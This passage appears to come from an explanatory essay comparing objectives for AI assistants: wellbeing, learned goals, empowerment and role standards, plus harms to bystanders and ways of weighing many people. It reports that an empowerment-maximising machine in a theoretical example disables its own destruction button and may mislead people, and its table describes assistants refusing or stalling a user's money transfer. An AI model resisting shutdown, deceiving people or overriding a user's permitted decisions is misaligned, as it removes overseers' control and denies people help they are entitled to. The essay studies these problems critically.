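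Some of its other behaviour is less welcome. In most versions of one example, the machine lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would end its help permanently. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them cooperate. All this comes from mathematics and informal argument about simple situations, and the researchers have not tested the objective on real people yet.

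The formula also doesn't account for which goals matter. If Nina could no longer see her sister, that could count the same as if she could no longer buy one brand of toothpaste. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight, which would make the approach more like an assistance game.

### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should aim to satisfy preferences only in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can easily say how much quality is worth to them. One of their reasons is the problem Carroll and colleagues described, that when someone's preferences change, an assistant can't use the preferences themselves to decide which to follow.

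They would train AI to meet the standards of its role, as we expect of a nurse or a referee. They think developers already do this without saying so. Raters who decide which answer is less harmful are applying a standard, regardless of what they would like to read. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that such training freezes the standard as it was when the developer collected the ratings.

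A good assistant, in their view, doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend one is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it won't hurt other people on the person's behalf. A developer could write most of this into a constitution like Anthropic's.

This comes closest to how people judge human helpers, and it doesn't require rating Nina's life with a single number. But people disagree about what a good assistant does, and some social norms are oppressive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide the standards collectively.

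### Someone who wants what harms them

Suppose Dan has lost £4,000 gambling and asks his assistant to move his rent money into his betting account. The approaches would probably lead to different responses:

| What the assistant aims at | Likely response | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's wellbeing | Refuse, or try to talk him out of it | It overrides his judgement about his own money |
| Dan's goal, which it has to learn | Check that he means it, then make the transfer | It helps him do something he may bitterly regret |
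| Dan's power to act | Stall, because losing his home would close off many options | It has to predict what he will do with the money |
| The standards of a good assistant | Depends on the role | A good butler may pay, and a good friend may argue |

A defender of assistance games could say that Dan's real goal is to be out of debt, and that the machine should serve that goal. But then the machine has to work out which of his desires are really his, and it could easily end up serving the desires he would have if he were better informed, which would make it hard to distinguish from a system that pursues his wellbeing.

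Empowerment doesn't avoid paternalism either. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it predicts they most probably won't. Dan would get less help than a neighbour who has never gambled, even if both made the same request. Many people would accept this, but it still depends on a judgement about what is good for Dan.

The approaches differ less if the assistant can wait. Asking Dan again at breakfast may save his home if he is wrong, and otherwise he misses one night of betting. A developer could train the assistant to delay irreversible decisions without settling which theory is correct. Delay won't help with someone who calmly makes the same harmful choice every morning, so the developer still has to decide whether the assistant should respect that choice.

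### People the assistant doesn't work for

Assistants also affect people who never agreed to use them. For instance, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms until nobody else on the team can find one.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A user and a bystander try to reach places on a five-by-five grid with boxes in the way, and an assistant that can move boxes learns to help only the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts. In 27% to 96% of them, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander had less control than when the assistant acted at random.

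The highest and lowest rates both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three moves. An assistant trained to work out the user's goal and pursue it reduced the bystander's control in 96% of layouts, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. One trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's control in only 27%. In another setting, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there.

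These are toy worlds, and a random assistant may sometimes free a bystander by accident, which would make the trained ones look worse. But the results show that an assistant can hurt one person by faithfully serving another, without any malice. In layouts where the bystander had lost control, Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. It increased the bystander's control in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that a designer has no way of knowing the right weights.

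Other effects are too spread out for any one user to notice. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and an assistant helps 50 of them with their applications. They get 7 of the jobs, and the other 50 people get 3. A randomised trial would find that the assistant raised people's chances from 6% to 14%, and its users would be happy with it. But if everyone used it, there would still be only 10 jobs, so the average applicant would be no better off, apart from any improvement in who got which job.

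Anderson and colleagues worry about similar effects on public life. An assistant that adapts to each user's views may please every user but leave them with fewer facts in common. Companies measure satisfaction one user at a time, and they check for polarisation or lost jobs afterwards, if at all. Asking users about their wellbeing over a longer period wouldn't fix this, since each person would still report only on their own life.

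### Adding people up

If a system affects many people, somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, there is only one kind of formula for doing this. Suppose everyone's preferences follow the usual axioms of expected utility, and so do the system's, and everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Its objective must then be a weighted sum:

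U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because people would choose equal weights if they had the same chance of being anyone.

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot blunter, which raises the wellbeing of 90 users by 1 point each and lowers that of 10 fragile users by 5 points each. If everyone counts equally, the net effect is 90 − 50 = 40 points, so the developer should make the change. If the fragile users count three times as much, the net effect is 90 − 150 = −60 points, so the developer should not. Philosophers call giving extra weight to the worst off prioritarianism.

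Heitzig and Potham go further, with a formula in which a number ξ controls how strongly the system protects the least powerful. If ξ is 2, no gain to three others who started with one bit of power each can make up for taking away one person's last bit. Protecting one person against a billion others in the same way takes a ξ of about 30, and the system would then give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power. Heitzig and Potham admit that their principles may seem extreme, and compare them to minimal individual rights.

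Ordinary RLHF already combines people's judgements, though few users know how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that it amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. This method ignores how strongly people feel, so a rater who finds a joke mildly funny counts as much as one who is humiliated by it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a harm would affect, or a veto to people with a special claim, such as writers whose work a model would copy.

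They are sceptical of any attempt to maximise everybody's preferences with one system, because nobody could do the calculation and any company or government able to build such a system would have little reason to make it impartial. They would rather have many systems, each following norms that the people affected have negotiated for its role, such as traffic rules for driverless cars. People can agree on such norms without agreeing about the good life. But negotiation favours whoever has more to bargain with, and Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AI systems will tend to serve the preferences of people who are rich or easy to observe.

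Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) argues for many systems on different grounds. Chess and mathematics have fixed goals and no hidden information, so an AI can get very good at them on its own. A chef's or shopkeeper's goals depend on local knowledge that changes all the time and that nobody can fully write down. The essay therefore proposes that people train models on their own knowledge and keep adjusting them. The company sells tools for doing this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument also explains why a central measure of wellbeing would miss so much. The argument is less helpful in Dan's case, because he could adjust his model to stop mentioning the rent.

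A few companies have asked the public to help decide how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had a representative group of about 1,000 people draft principles for a model. The model trained on them showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with. The company still made the final decisions, and it rejected some suggestions as too risky, including customised political content.

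A survey of 1,000 people can estimate the share of people who hold a view to within about 3 percentage points, but it will include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If a blunter chatbot would hurt that group, its members' answers will hardly change the overall result.
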